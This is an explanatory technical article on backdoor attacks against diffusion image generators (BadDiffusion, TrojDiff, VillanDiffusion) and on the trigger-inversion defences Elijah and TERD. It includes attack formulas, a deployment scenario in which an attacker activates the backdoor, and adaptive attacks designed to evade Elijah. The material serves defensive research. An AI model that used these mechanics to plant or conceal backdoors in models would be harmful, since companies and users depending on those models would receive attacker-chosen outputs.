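# Recovering hidden triggers from backdoored diffusion models: how the methods work and when the search fails

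## Diffusion models, their backdoors, and what a defender tries to recover

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a picture remains. A backdoor in such a model is a hidden second behaviour. The model makes ordinary pictures from ordinary noise, but when someone adds a particular pattern (the trigger) to the starting noise, it produces an image that an attacker chose in advance (the target). Trigger inversion is a defender's attempt to work out the trigger from the model alone. The defender takes a candidate pattern, measures how the model responds to it, and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that lowers an error measure.

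Diffusion models became competitive with other image generators around 2020. The first backdoor attacks on them appeared in 2022 and 2023, and the first defence built on trigger inversion appeared later in 2023. Both the attacks and the defences rely on the same short formula for adding noise to an image.

### Adding noise and taking it away

The usual formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, and researchers refer to this type of model as DDPM. It begins with a noising process that involves no learning. Take a training image x_0 and mix in a little Gaussian noise, then a little more, over T timesteps. The variance of the noise added at step t is β_t, a small number fixed in advance. Write α_t for 1 − β_t and ᾱ_t for the product of all the α values up to step t. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, there is no need to go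 through the steps one at a time, and the noisy image at any timestep is

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε, where ε ~ N(0, I).

N(0, I) is noise in which each pixel value is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. As t grows, the weight on the image falls and the weight on the noise rises. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 and increased β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With that schedule, the image has a weight of 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, while the noise has a weight of 0.96 halfway through and almost exactly 1 at the end. They calculated that x_T differs from pure noise by only about 10⁻⁵ bits per dimension.

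The learning is all in the reverse direction. A neural network, the noise predictor M(x_t, t), takes a noisy image and its timestep and returns an estimate of the noise ε inside it. To train it, one draws an image, a timestep and some noise at random, builds x_t from the formula, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error ‖ε − M(x_t, t)‖². An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because one can solve the noising formula for x_0. At high noise levels that estimate is very rough, so the sampler (the procedure that generates images) takes only a small step towards it and then asks the network again:

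x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·M(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z.

Here z is fresh noise and σ_t sets its size. After a thousand such steps the result is a new image.

Generation starts from N(0, I) because the noising process ends at practically this distribution whatever image it begins with, so anyone can draw a starting point x_T without having an image. Ordinary training therefore shows the network only mean-zero noise at timestep T. Whoever controls the training can choose how the network behaves on noise with a different mean.

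### A second noising process

An attacker uses that freedom by training the network on two noising processes at once, the ordinary one and a second that begins at the target instead of a training image. In its simplest version, the second process ends at N(r, I), noise with the same spread as in the ordinary process but with the trigger r as its mean. The trigger has the same dimensions as an image, so r can be a small patch with zeros everywhere else or a pattern covering the whole frame. Once the network can reverse both processes, the mean of the starting noise determines which one it reverses.

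Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced an attack of this kind, BadDiffusion. Its second process is

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r,

where x_0 is now the target. The target and the trigger have weights that always add up to 1, so the trigger fades in exactly as the target fades out. In one demonstration the researchers took a public model that generates faces at 256 × 256 pixels, used a drawing of eyeglasses as the trigger and chose a picture of a cat as the target. From ordinary noise the altered model still produced faces. From noise with the eyeglasses added it produced the cat, whichever noise they drew.

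The backdoor caused no loss of image quality that might have revealed the attack. Image generators are commonly evaluated with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a batch of generated images with real ones; lower is better. Even when half of the training examples carried the trigger and the target, the backdoored face model's FID was about 10% lower than that of the clean model it came from.

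Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, published an attack with a slightly different second process:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·γ·ε + √(1−ᾱ_t)·r, with r = (1−γ)·δ.

The attacker picks an image δ and a blending factor γ between 0 and 1. The backdoored diffusion process ends at N(r, γ²I), where r = (1 − γ)δ, so the trigger both shifts the mean of the starting noise and narrows its spread. With γ = 0.6, which Chen and colleagues used for whole-image triggers, the starting point is 40% a picture of Hello Kitty and 60% noise. For a patch trigger, γ varies from pixel to pixel. It is 0.1 inside a white square in the corner and 1 everywhere else, which leaves the noise there unchanged. Raising γ to 0.9 for a whole-image trigger makes the trigger fainter, so triggered and ordinary starting noise overlap more, and the share of images that came out in the intended class fell from about 90% to 83%.

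TrojDiff also widened the choice of targets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, Chen and colleagues trained some models to produce a single picture of Mickey Mouse, others to produce horses (a class in the dataset), and others to produce handwritten eights, which are not in the dataset. With the Hello Kitty trigger, a separate classifier recognised 90.1% of the "horse" outputs as horses, against 90.0% for real test photographs of horses, and it recognised 99.3% of the eights. Quality on ordinary noise hardly changed. Averaged over the two trigger types, FID rose by at most 0.20 compared with a model fine-tuned on clean data alone. A defender therefore cannot assume that a backdoor produces the same picture every time.

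The third attack, VillanDiffusion, came in 2023 from the same researchers as BadDiffusion. It treats noising as a continuous process, which a stochastic differential equation describes:

dx_t = f(x_t, t)·dt + H(t)·r·dt + g(t)·dw.

The first term is the usual drift that shrinks the image, the middle term adds the trigger at a rate H(t), and the last term adds the usual random noise. The attacker can choose any H(t) that adds up to 1 over the whole process. BadDiffusion works only on DDPM, but this generality lets VillanDiffusion also cover latent diffusion models, which run the same kind of process on a compressed version of the image and decompress the result at the end.

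### The common form

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, a paper that proposes one of the main inversion methods, put the three attacks into a single equation:

x_t = a·x_0 + b(t)·ε + c(t)·r.

The coefficients a and b(t) are those of the ordinary noising process. (For TrojDiff, Mo and colleagues count the blending factor γ as part of the trigger and search for it as well.) The attacker adds c(t), the amount of trigger in the noisy image at each timestep. At t = 0 there is no noise and x_t has to be the target itself, so c(0) = 0. At t = T the trigger has to be at full strength, because the attacker will later feed the model noise plus r, so c(T) = 1.

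Between those endpoints, the attacks differ considerably. The table gives c(t) for the two attacks that have explicit formulas, computed on the DDPM schedule of Ho and colleagues.

| Timestep t | Weight of the target, √ᾱ_t | c(t) in BadDiffusion | c(t) in TrojDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 1000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

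At timestep 100, TrojDiff has mixed in six times as much of its trigger as BadDiffusion has. A defender who assumes the wrong attack and tests a candidate pattern at an early timestep will therefore use the wrong strength. VillanDiffusion has no fixed curve for trigger strength, because c(t) accumulates from whichever H(t) the attacker chose.

The trigger displaces the average noisy image by c(t)·r. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first inversion-based defence for diffusion models, calls this displacement the distribution shift and identifies it as the feature that all three attacks share.

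A second coefficient, the shift scale λ, applies to the output of the noise predictor. In BadDiffusion the network learns to return ε + λ·r on triggered inputs, which is the noise plus a multiple of the trigger. This allows the attack to work with the unmodified sampler. The sampler subtracts a fraction of whatever the network returns, so each step removes some of the trigger along with some of the noise, until the target is left. For BadDiffusion, λ = √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t). On the DDPM schedule this comes to 0.50 at the final timestep, although Mo and colleagues give the limit there as 1.

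In TrojDiff, λ is zero at every timestep, so the network estimates only the noise and does not remove the trigger. Chen and colleagues wrote a separate sampling procedure that subtracts the right amount of r at each step. An and colleagues point out that the attacker has to switch to this procedure manually. An attacker using TrojDiff therefore needs control over the sampling code as well as the starting noise, while BadDiffusion requires control over only the starting noise.

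### What the defender knows

An and colleagues describe a plausible case in which a start-up downloads a pre-trained diffusion model from a public repository, fine-tunes it for its own product, and sells image generation to users. If the model has a backdoor whose target is an illegal or offensive image, an attacker who can activate the trigger can damage the company's business or expose it to prosecution.

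The attacker needs a way to get the trigger into the model's input. This is hard if the service generates all its starting noise on its own servers and accepts no other input. It is easier if the service also repairs or completes pictures that customers upload. Chou and colleagues found that BadDiffusion works in this setting too. When a damaged picture contained the trigger, the model produced the attacker's target image instead of repairing the picture.

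The start-up's normal checks would not help much. In the scenario Chou and colleagues describe, the user measures the downloaded model's quality and accepts the model if the results match the publisher's advertised figures, but a backdoored model can easily match them. Fine-tuning on the company's own data is not a reliable fix either, since the backdoor survived when An and colleagues tried plain fine-tuning.

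Chou and colleagues found one countermeasure by chance, and it takes little compute. At every denoising step the sampler can estimate the finished image. Clipping that estimate to the valid range of pixel values largely stops the backdoor from working and preserves the quality of ordinary images. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and cautioned that more advanced attacks might get round it. If the company uses clipping, it still won't know whether its model had a backdoor. A second countermeasure perturbs the network's neurons in the hope that a backdoored model will collapse towards its target. It was too unstable to rely on, because raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made its error explode.

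The defender, a company that wants to know what is in the model, has the weights, which researchers call white-box access. It can feed any input to the noise predictor at any timestep, read the output, and compute how the output would change with each pixel of the input, which is what gradient descent requires. The noising schedule comes with the model, so the defender also knows a and b(t). It does not know the trigger, the target, or the attacker's coefficients c(t) and λ, and may not know which attack, if any, took place. An and colleagues also assume no access to the original training data, so their search does not use it.

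At the final timestep, t = T, the target's weight is almost zero and c(T) is 1, so the common form reduces to x_T ≈ ε + r. The defender can construct this input for any candidate pattern by drawing noise and adding the pattern, without knowing the target or guessing the shape of c(t). The defender still does not know which network response would indicate the trigger, because that depends on λ, which ranges from 0 in TrojDiff to about 0.5 in BadDiffusion even at this timestep.

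The triggers discussed so far are in the noise. Attackers can also hide a trigger in the text prompt of a text-to-image model, and recovering it requires other methods.

### Inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion is older than backdoors in diffusion models. It comes from work on image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture, where backdoors are simpler. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates whenever a specific symbol appears in the photograph.

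Their method treats such a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean classifier give the same wrong label to pictures of all sorts normally takes a large change to those pictures. In a backdoored classifier, a small change is enough for one label, because the trigger is itself such a change. The defender therefore searches, for each label, for the smallest perturbation that pushes pictures from other classes into that label, and then compares the sizes. A label with an unusually small perturbation is suspect, and the perturbation is an estimate of the trigger. The defender can confirm the finding by stamping the pattern on clean pictures and measuring what share of them change label; An and colleagues mention 90% as a typical threshold for declaring the model backdoored.

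Nearly every part of this procedure depends on labels, and the diffusion models discussed here have none. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has ten possible target labels, so ten searches cover every case. But the target of a backdoored diffusion model can be any image. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, so a defender cannot run a search for every possible target.

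The defender also cannot reuse the error measure from trigger inversion in classifiers, a classification loss that is low when the network assigns high probability to the label under test. The noise predictor returns an image-sized array of numbers instead of probabilities, and without the target or λ, the defender cannot know in advance what that array should contain. The output for a given input also varies with the timestep, whereas a classifier produces its output in one pass.

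A defender searching a diffusion model also lacks a baseline for comparison. When a classifier has ten labels, nine of them normally show what an innocent perturbation looks like, and the tenth stands out. A search on a diffusion model yields only one pattern. The defender also cannot count how often that pattern succeeds, as with a classifier, because success means producing the target, which is unknown. If noise plus the recovered pattern gives a strange picture, that may be the attacker's target, or it may be what a clean model produces when its starting noise has the wrong mean.

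### Recovering, deciding, removing

An and colleagues divided the defence of a diffusion model into three stages, and this division is also convenient for describing later methods.

The defender first uses gradient descent to search for the trigger. The pattern where the search ends is called the inverted trigger, r̂. There is no classification loss to guide the search, so the method needs another property that a real trigger has and an arbitrary pattern lacks. An and colleagues look for a pattern that shifts the network's output in proportion to the pattern itself. Mo and colleagues compare the network's errors on two independent draws of noise, so that the unknown λ cancels out. Gradient descent also produces an r̂ on a clean model, so obtaining one is not evidence of an attack.

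That is why deciding whether the model is backdoored is a separate, second stage. An and colleagues add r̂ to many draws of noise, generate a batch of images, and check them for signs of a common target. They expect a backdoored model to keep producing the attacker's picture and a clean one to produce varied images of poor quality. Mo and colleagues instead compare the noise distribution that r̂ implies with the ordinary one, partly because TrojDiff had shown that a target can be a whole class of different pictures. They also use r̂ to screen individual inputs, a task outside the original scheme, so that a service could refuse starting noise that appears to carry the trigger.

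If the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor, the company can discard it, but the model may be excellent in every other respect. The alternative is the third stage, removal. In An and colleagues' version, the defender trains the network further so that its output on noise with r̂ added matches its output on the same noise without it. The training also keeps the network's output on ordinary noise close to that of a frozen copy, because otherwise the clean behaviour could drift towards the backdoor. This stage requires clean images, but the suspect model can generate them, and An and colleagues report that using generated images gives results competitive with using 10% of the real data.

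Both later stages use r̂. If the first search ends at a pattern with no special effect, the images in the second stage will show no common target, and the defender will judge a backdoored model clean. If it ends at a pattern that has an effect but isn't the attacker's, the defender may correctly identify the model as backdoored but use the wrong pattern to repair it.

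## Elijah: finding a pattern that shifts the model's output in proportion

For a trigger to work, the distribution shift it causes has to last through the whole denoising process, so the network has to carry the shift from each step to the next. An and colleagues based Elijah on this requirement. If a defender finds a pattern that the network carries along in the same way, that pattern is a candidate trigger.

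Elijah first appeared as a workshop paper, *How to remove backdoors in diffusion models?*, and An and colleagues posted the full version in November 2023. In 2025, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* still listed only Elijah and TERD as defences that include trigger inversion. Other defences of the period, such as DisDet and UFID, check which trigger in a list of candidates is real, but a company with a downloaded model has no such list.

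### From a preserved shift to a loss

Take ordinary noisy images x_t at some timestep and add a candidate pattern r̂ to them at the strength c(t) that the attack uses there. The condition that a trigger should meet is

E[M(x_t + c(t)·r̂, t)] − E[M(x_t, t)] = λ·r̂,

where E stands for the average over many noisy images. The left side is the change in the network's average output when the pattern is present. The right side is a multiple of the pattern itself. A pattern that meets the condition therefore comes out of the network with the same shape that it had going in, only stronger or weaker.

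An and colleagues assume this linear relation and justify it by their results. BadDiffusion's training also gives a direct reason to expect it, because the attacker trains the network to return ε + λ·r on triggered inputs. If the trigger is a white square, the average output contains a fainter white square in the same place. The attacker doesn't train the network to do this for other patterns, such as a stripe or a random texture. A search can improve a candidate trigger by reducing the difference between the network's output and the output the relation requires.

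The condition is simpler for a network that predicts noise. The noise it estimates averages zero, so its outputs on ordinary inputs do too, and the second term on the left drops out. (An and colleagues keep that term for networks that predict something else.) The remaining condition must still hold at every timestep, and it contains c(t), which the defender doesn't know.

An and colleagues deal with both problems by using only the final timestep. There the ordinary input is pure noise ε and the trigger is at full strength, so c(T) = 1. The quantity to minimise becomes

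Loss(r̂) = ‖E[M(ε + r̂, T)] − λ·r̂‖, where ε ~ N(0, I).

The defender can compute this loss for any candidate trigger. For a BadDiffusion model with λ set to 0.5, the true trigger produces an average output of half the trigger, which brings the loss close to zero.

The derivation is loose about what λ means. An and colleagues treat it as the amount of trigger left in the image one step later. For BadDiffusion at the final timestep, that amount is about 0.99, since one step out of a thousand hardly changes the image. But these networks output an estimate of the noise, not the next image, and the trigger appears in that estimate scaled by about 0.5. The loss is valid if λ is this second quantity, the scale of the shift in the network's output.

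### Why only the final timestep

The defender could in principle sum the loss over all timesteps to test whether the network carries the pattern through the whole process. An and colleagues decided against this because of the computation required. The defender can't sample an intermediate noisy image directly without a picture to start from, so they would have to begin with pure noise and run the model step by step down to the timestep in question. They would also have to repeat those steps after every update, because the candidate changes each time.

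The shortcut makes each update require less computation than in a later method, *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024), which searches over many timesteps. To compute the gradient at timestep t, *PureDiffusion* has to go back through the network T − t times. With a thousand timesteps and t drawn at random, a single update takes about 500 passes on average, compared with one for Elijah.

With the shortcut, the defender also does not have to guess c(t). Only λ remains unknown, and the defender must choose a value for it to evaluate the loss.

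### Running the search

In outline, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Fill r̂ with random values drawn uniformly from 0 up to 1.
2. Draw a batch of noise, add r̂ to each draw and run the noise predictor at timestep T.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every value in r̂, and update r̂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new noise for a fixed number of rounds, then return r̂.

An and colleagues make the updates with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value, at a learning rate of 0.1. They use 100 rounds for DDPM and for noise conditional score networks (NCSN), an older type of diffusion model that adds noise without scaling down the image's pixel values. They use only 10 for latent diffusion models and for models that use faster samplers based on ordinary differential equations (ODEs). Each round moves a value by roughly the learning rate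 at most, so ten rounds can shift it by about 1, and a short search ends fairly near its random starting point.

The batch size matters because the loss contains an average over all possible noise, which a batch only approximates. The noise left in each value of the average has a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 100 draws and about 0.22 with 20. An and colleagues use 100 draws for 32 × 32 images, but GPU memory limits them to 50 at 128 × 128 and 20 at 256 × 256. They acknowledge that larger batches would be better.

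The search takes little compute. On a DDPM for 32 × 32 images, it runs 100 noisy inputs through the network 100 times, which takes 10,000 evaluations plus the gradient computations. Ordinary DDPM sampling takes 1,000 evaluations per image, so generating ten images takes about as many.

An and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on a subset of their models and kept 0.5, which best separated backdoored models from clean ones. That value may not recover the trigger most accurately. They also don't report excluding those models from the main test. The value 0.5 happens to match BadDiffusion's shift scale at the final timestep, but not TrojDiff's, which is zero. Mo and colleagues regard 0.5 as a heuristic compromise between the two attacks and warn that it could make the defence fail in difficult cases.

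### Deciding from sixteen images

When the search is over, the defender adds r̂ to 16 fresh draws of noise and lets the model generate 16 complete images. If r̂ activates a backdoor with a single target picture, the images should be nearly identical. To measure this without knowing the target, An and colleagues introduced the uniformity score, the average distance between pairs of generated images:

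S = average of ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Sixteen images make 120 pairs. The score is zero if the images are identical and rises as they become more varied, so despite its name, a low score means high uniformity.

An and colleagues also compute the total variation of the images, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is high for a noisy picture. Low total variation is a second sign of a backdoor, because an attacker's target is normally a recognisable image with fairly smooth areas, while a clean model should respond to the shifted noise with poorer, noisier pictures. In an example on their conference poster, a backdoored model has a uniformity score of 0.0001 and a total variation of 2,849, while a clean one has 0.4757 and 4,398.

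Most models will not be this far apart, so the defender needs a rule for telling backdoored models from clean ones. An and colleagues propose two rules, and the choice between them depends on which other models the defender has.

A defender who has some clean models and some with a known attack can run the search on all of them, record both measurements for each, and train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Random forests work well with two measurements on such different scales. In their experiments, An and colleagues left the attack being tested out of the training data. To test detection of TrojDiff, for instance, they trained the forest on clean models and models with the other attacks.

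A defender that has only clean models can set a threshold by running the search on each one and taking the value below which 5% of the scores fall. Any suspect model that scores below this value counts as backdoored. The false alarm rate is then about 5%, and raising the threshold would miss fewer backdoored models but cause more false alarms. Each measurement has its own threshold and can be used alone.

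Either way, the defender needs a collection of reference models. Elijah's search and detection require no images, which An and colleagues count as an advantage, but a start-up that has downloaded one model would still have to find or train a fair number of comparable clean ones. These serve as the baseline for comparison, as a classifier's other labels do in *Neural Cleanse*.

### Removing the backdoor

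To repair the suspect network, the defender freezes a copy of it, M_old, and continues training the original, M_new, to minimize the sum of three loss terms.

The repair term is E‖M_new(ε + r̂, T) − M_old(ε, T)‖. Minimizing it trains the network to respond to noise with the inverted trigger as a frozen copy of the old network responds to the same noise without the trigger. Because the frozen copy doesn't change, the network can't reduce this term by treating ordinary noise as if it carried the trigger.

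The anchor term is E‖M_new(ε, T) − M_old(ε, T)‖, which keeps the network's response to ordinary noise where it was.

These two terms disable the attacker's trigger quickly. On a BadDiffusion model with a stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target, noise with the true trigger no longer produced the hat after 20 updates. But when An and colleagues ran their search again on the repaired model, they found a different pattern that still produced the hat, so the repair had not removed the backdoor.

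This may happen because both terms apply only at the final timestep and only to one pattern, while the attacker trained the path to the target at all timesteps. Training for longer might eventually remove it, but An and colleagues expected many more updates to damage the ordinary images. Instead, they added the usual diffusion training loss on clean pictures. This third term covers all timesteps and keeps image quality steady while the other two act on the backdoor, which is why removal needs images and the earlier stages do not.

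Fine-tuning on clean pictures alone doesn't remove the backdoor. When An and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 10% of the real training data without the other terms, the attack success rate stayed close to 100%. With all three terms, it dropped to zero within five epochs.

A defender who has no real training data can instead use images that the suspect model generates from ordinary noise. This isn't an option when repairing a classifier, which doesn't generate images. An and colleagues compared the two sources on BadDiffusion models, using the same number of images from each. The curves for attack success overlapped, and image quality followed a similar course with both sources.

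### Results on 447 models

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. They downloaded the clean models from Hugging Face or trained them, and got the backdoored ones from the attacks' creators or made them with the official code. Three of the colleagues (Sheng-Yen Chou, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho) had also created BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. The models included DDPM, NCSN and latent diffusion models, used 13 samplers in total, and were trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 photographs of faces.

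Elijah reports the effect of removing the backdoor as relative changes. A change of −1.00 in attack success rate means the attack no longer works at all. Image quality is measured with FID, which compares the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images. A change of 0.10 means the model's FID is 10% higher after the repair, and higher is worse.

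| Attack | Model and dataset | Random forest accuracy | Uniformity threshold accuracy | Total variation threshold accuracy | Change in attack success | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.2% | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100% | 96.4% | −1.00 | 0.04 |
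| TrojDiff | DDPM with a faster sampler (DDIM), CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100% | 96.4% | −1.00 | 0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.96 | 0.17 |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | −1.00 | −0.31 |
| VillanDiffusion | ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | −1.00 | 0.17 |

The random forest was right almost every time, and the thresholds, which use only clean models, were nearly as accurate. The lowest accuracy for a threshold was 92.0%, for the uniformity score on BadDiffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The total variation threshold reached 98.2% on the same models, which is some support for measuring both uniformity and total variation.

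An and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each setting and no separate false alarm rate. They kept a fifth of the clean models for testing, about 30 of 151. One mistake among 30 clean models is an error rate of more than 3%, so the experiment provides much better evidence of how often Elijah detects these attacks than of how often it wrongly flags a clean model.

The detector identified nearly all TrojDiff models, a better result than the derivation suggests. TrojDiff's network doesn't return any part of the trigger, so the true trigger does not bring the loss to zero when λ is 0.5. But detection only requires that r̂ make the model produce similar images, and a pattern can do this without matching the attacker's. An and colleagues noticed that their inverted triggers usually differ from the true ones and did not consider this a problem for detection or removal. They also define attack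 success as closeness to one target image, which does not suit TrojDiff backdoors whose target is a whole class of images. Mo and colleagues question the uniformity score for the same reason.

Averaged over the seven rows, attack success changed by −0.99 and FID by 0.03. The FID average is better than most of the individual results because FID improved by 31% for the latent diffusion models. Without them, FID worsened by about 8.5% on average. With the ODE samplers, it worsened by 14% to 25%. An and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the size of the face models and to some other models' sensitivity to training on small datasets.

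They calculated these changes from 2,048 generated images per model, a small sample for FID, because generating that many with an NCSN took more than two hours on one professional graphics card and they had hundreds of models to process. They used the same number of images before and after the repair, so they consider the comparison informative even if the absolute values are less so. With so many models, they also ran the search and the repair only once on each, so the results don't show how much the outcome for one model depends on the random starting pattern.

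In two smaller experiments, Elijah detected every backdoor, and none of the triggers worked after the repair. One experiment used TrojDiff to plant white-square triggers from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels, and the other used BadDiffusion with poisoning rates from 5% to 90%. Elijah also detected and repaired a backdoored inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, with almost no loss in the model's ability to do that task. However, the largest square covers only 8% of a CIFAR-10 image, and Truong and Le later reported that Elijah's search gets worse quickly when the trigger grows or changes shape.

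### Attackers who know the method

Attackers can adapt to a published defence, so An and colleagues also tried to build backdoors that Elijah would miss. They made two attempts, both assuming that the attacker knows exactly how Elijah works.

One attack added Elijah's removal objective to its training to try to create a backdoor that produces no visible shift at the final timestep, but the backdoor failed to form. An and colleagues had expected this because the added objective trains the network to suppress the same shift that the attack trains it to produce.

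The other attempt exploited Elijah's shortcut of examining only the final timestep. The attackers trained that timestep on clean data and planted the shift in the remaining ones. This also failed. An and colleagues explain that generation begins at the final timestep, so a network that behaves cleanly there does not provide the shift that the next step was trained to receive.

They describe both failures in a few sentences and give no success rates, so it is hard to judge how close either attempt came or how much effort went into tuning it. Both attempts also keep the basic design of the three known attacks, in which a fixed pattern shifts the average of the starting noise. The argument that a backdoor must be detectable by Elijah to work applies to attacks of that design.

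## TERD: removing the attacker's unknown coefficient from the search

Elijah's search depends on a guessed value of the shift scale λ. TERD (Trigger Estimation and Refinement for Diffusion), which Mo and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, uses a loss that does not depend on λ. It classifies a model as backdoored or clean by examining the inverted trigger instead of the images the trigger produces.

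### Two draws of noise

The three attacks share one noising equation, so they also share one training loss. When a noisy image x_t carries the target and the trigger, the attacker trains the network to minimise

‖M(x_t, t) − ε − λ·r‖.

Mo and colleagues write λ as d(t) because its value can change between timesteps. They also give the term d(t)·r the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the method. A defender who doesn't know λ can't simply minimise this expression over candidate patterns. In VillanDiffusion, λ depends on the function H(t) that the attacker chose, so no published formula gives its value.

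Mo and colleagues remove the unknown coefficient λ by drawing noise twice. The defender takes one image, one timestep and one candidate pattern, and builds two noisy inputs from them using independent noises ε_1 and ε_2. The defender then runs both inputs through the network and subtracts from each output the noise that went into that input, which leaves two errors, e_1 and e_2. If the pattern is the true trigger and the network has learned the backdoor perfectly, both errors equal λ·r, so their difference is zero for any value of λ.

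If the trigger is 1 at some pixel and the two noise values there are 0.3 and −1.2, a BadDiffusion network with λ = 0.5 returns 0.8 and −0.7, so both errors are 0.5. A TrojDiff network returns 0.3 and −1.2, so both errors are 0. The difference between the two errors is therefore zero for either attack. With a pattern the network has not learned, the errors should vary with the noise, which gives gradient descent a difference to reduce.

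The triangle inequality connects this difference to the attacker's loss:

½‖e_1 − λ·r‖ + ½‖e_2 − λ·r‖ ≥ ½‖e_1 − e_2‖.

The left side is the attacker's training loss averaged over the two draws, and the right side is a lower bound that the defender can compute. Successful backdoor training brings the left side close to zero at the true trigger, so the right side must be close to zero there too. But a wrong pattern can also make the bound zero by producing two large but equal errors, even though the attacker's loss is then high.

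The derivation also works for networks that estimate something other than noise. The defender subtracts whatever the network should return for an ordinary input, which in a continuous-time model is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. For TrojDiff, the search must also recover the blending factor γ, which Mo and colleagues fix at 1 for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used would therefore have to run both versions of the search.

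All of this assumes that the attacker adds a fixed r to every triggered input. *BadRSSD* (2026) describes an attack with no such fixed pattern and reports that the attack defeats TERD.

### A reward for patterns that are not zero

The all-zero pattern always scores well on this loss. With nothing added to the noise, a backdoored network works as an ordinary noise predictor, so both errors are small and so is their difference. Mo and colleagues therefore subtract a reward for size:

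Loss(r̂) = ‖e_1 − e_2‖ − w·‖r̂‖.

TERD sets the penalty weight w to 0.00005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 for larger images. The reward is described in the paper's text as an l1 norm (the sum of the absolute values in the pattern), but it is written in the equation as an l2 norm (the Euclidean length).

The choice of norm changes how much the reward can lengthen the pattern. TERD makes 4,000 updates with a learning rate of at most 0.5. With plain gradient descent, the l2 reward alone could lengthen the pattern by at most 4,000 × 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.1. The l1 reward could add up to 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 pattern, for a total length of about 5.5. For comparison, a 14 × 14 patch with the value 1 in all three colour channels has a length of 24. Under either reading, the reward can favour a real trigger over an all-zero pattern when both give equal errors, but most of the movement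 from the random starting pattern to the trigger has to come from reducing the errors.

Mo and colleagues expect the search on a clean model to return a pattern close to zero, because they believe no other pattern makes the two errors agree. They don't prove this, although their test for backdoored models relies on it.

### First stage: a random image in place of the target

To compute the loss, the defender needs noisy images of the kind that the attacker used in training, and those contain the unknown target. Close to the final timestep, however, the target has almost no weight. In the first stage, which Mo and colleagues call trigger estimation, the defender draws t from the last 1% of the timesteps (they write this range as T − δ to T, with δ = 0.01T) and uses

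x_t = a·x̂_0 + b(t)·ε + r̂,

where x̂_0 is an image of pure Gaussian noise that stands in for the target. The coefficient c(t) has disappeared because it is nearly 1 in this range. On the DDPM schedule with a thousand steps, the lowest timestep in the range is 990. There the image has a weight of 0.007, and c(t) in BadDiffusion is 0.993, so neither approximation costs much.

This stage of the search makes 3,000 updates, each with a new stand-in image, a new timestep and two new noises. The updates use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient. The learning rate starts at 0.5 and falls along a cosine curve.

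Mo and colleagues justify the stand-in image with their Theorem 4.1. Let p_t be the distribution of noisy images that start from the target, and q_t the distribution of those that start from the stand-in. By the theorem, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p_t and q_t, which measures how much the first distribution differs from the second, never increases as t grows.

The proof begins with a change of variables. For BadDiffusion, dividing x_t by √ᾱ_t and subtracting the trigger's contribution leaves the starting image plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/ᾱ_t − 1. That variance rises with t, so the rescaled image behaves like a particle in Brownian motion, whose density obeys the heat equation. Mo and colleagues insert the heat equation into the derivative of the KL divergence and integrate by parts. The result is minus one half of the average squared difference between the gradients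 of the two log-densities. Because a square can't be negative, the divergence can't increase. They treat TrojDiff in the same way and VillanDiffusion as a continuous version of BadDiffusion.

The theorem assumes that both densities are smooth and fall off quickly enough for the boundary terms in the integrals to vanish. It also assumes that the target and the stand-in go through the same process with the same trigger. Whether the substitution is safe depends on the size of the divergence at a particular timestep, but the theorem gives only the direction in which the divergence changes.

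On the DDPM schedule, the worst case for a single 32 × 32 colour target is an image in which every value is at one end of the range from −1 to 1. For that target, the divergence between the two distributions is about 125 at timestep 500 and about 0.08 at timestep 990. A defender who used random stand-ins halfway through the process would be testing the network on inputs quite unlike the attacker's, but in the last 1% of timesteps the two kinds of input are hard to tell apart.

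None of this guarantees that gradient descent finds the trigger, because the theorem concerns the network's input images and has no bearing on how many patterns lower the loss.

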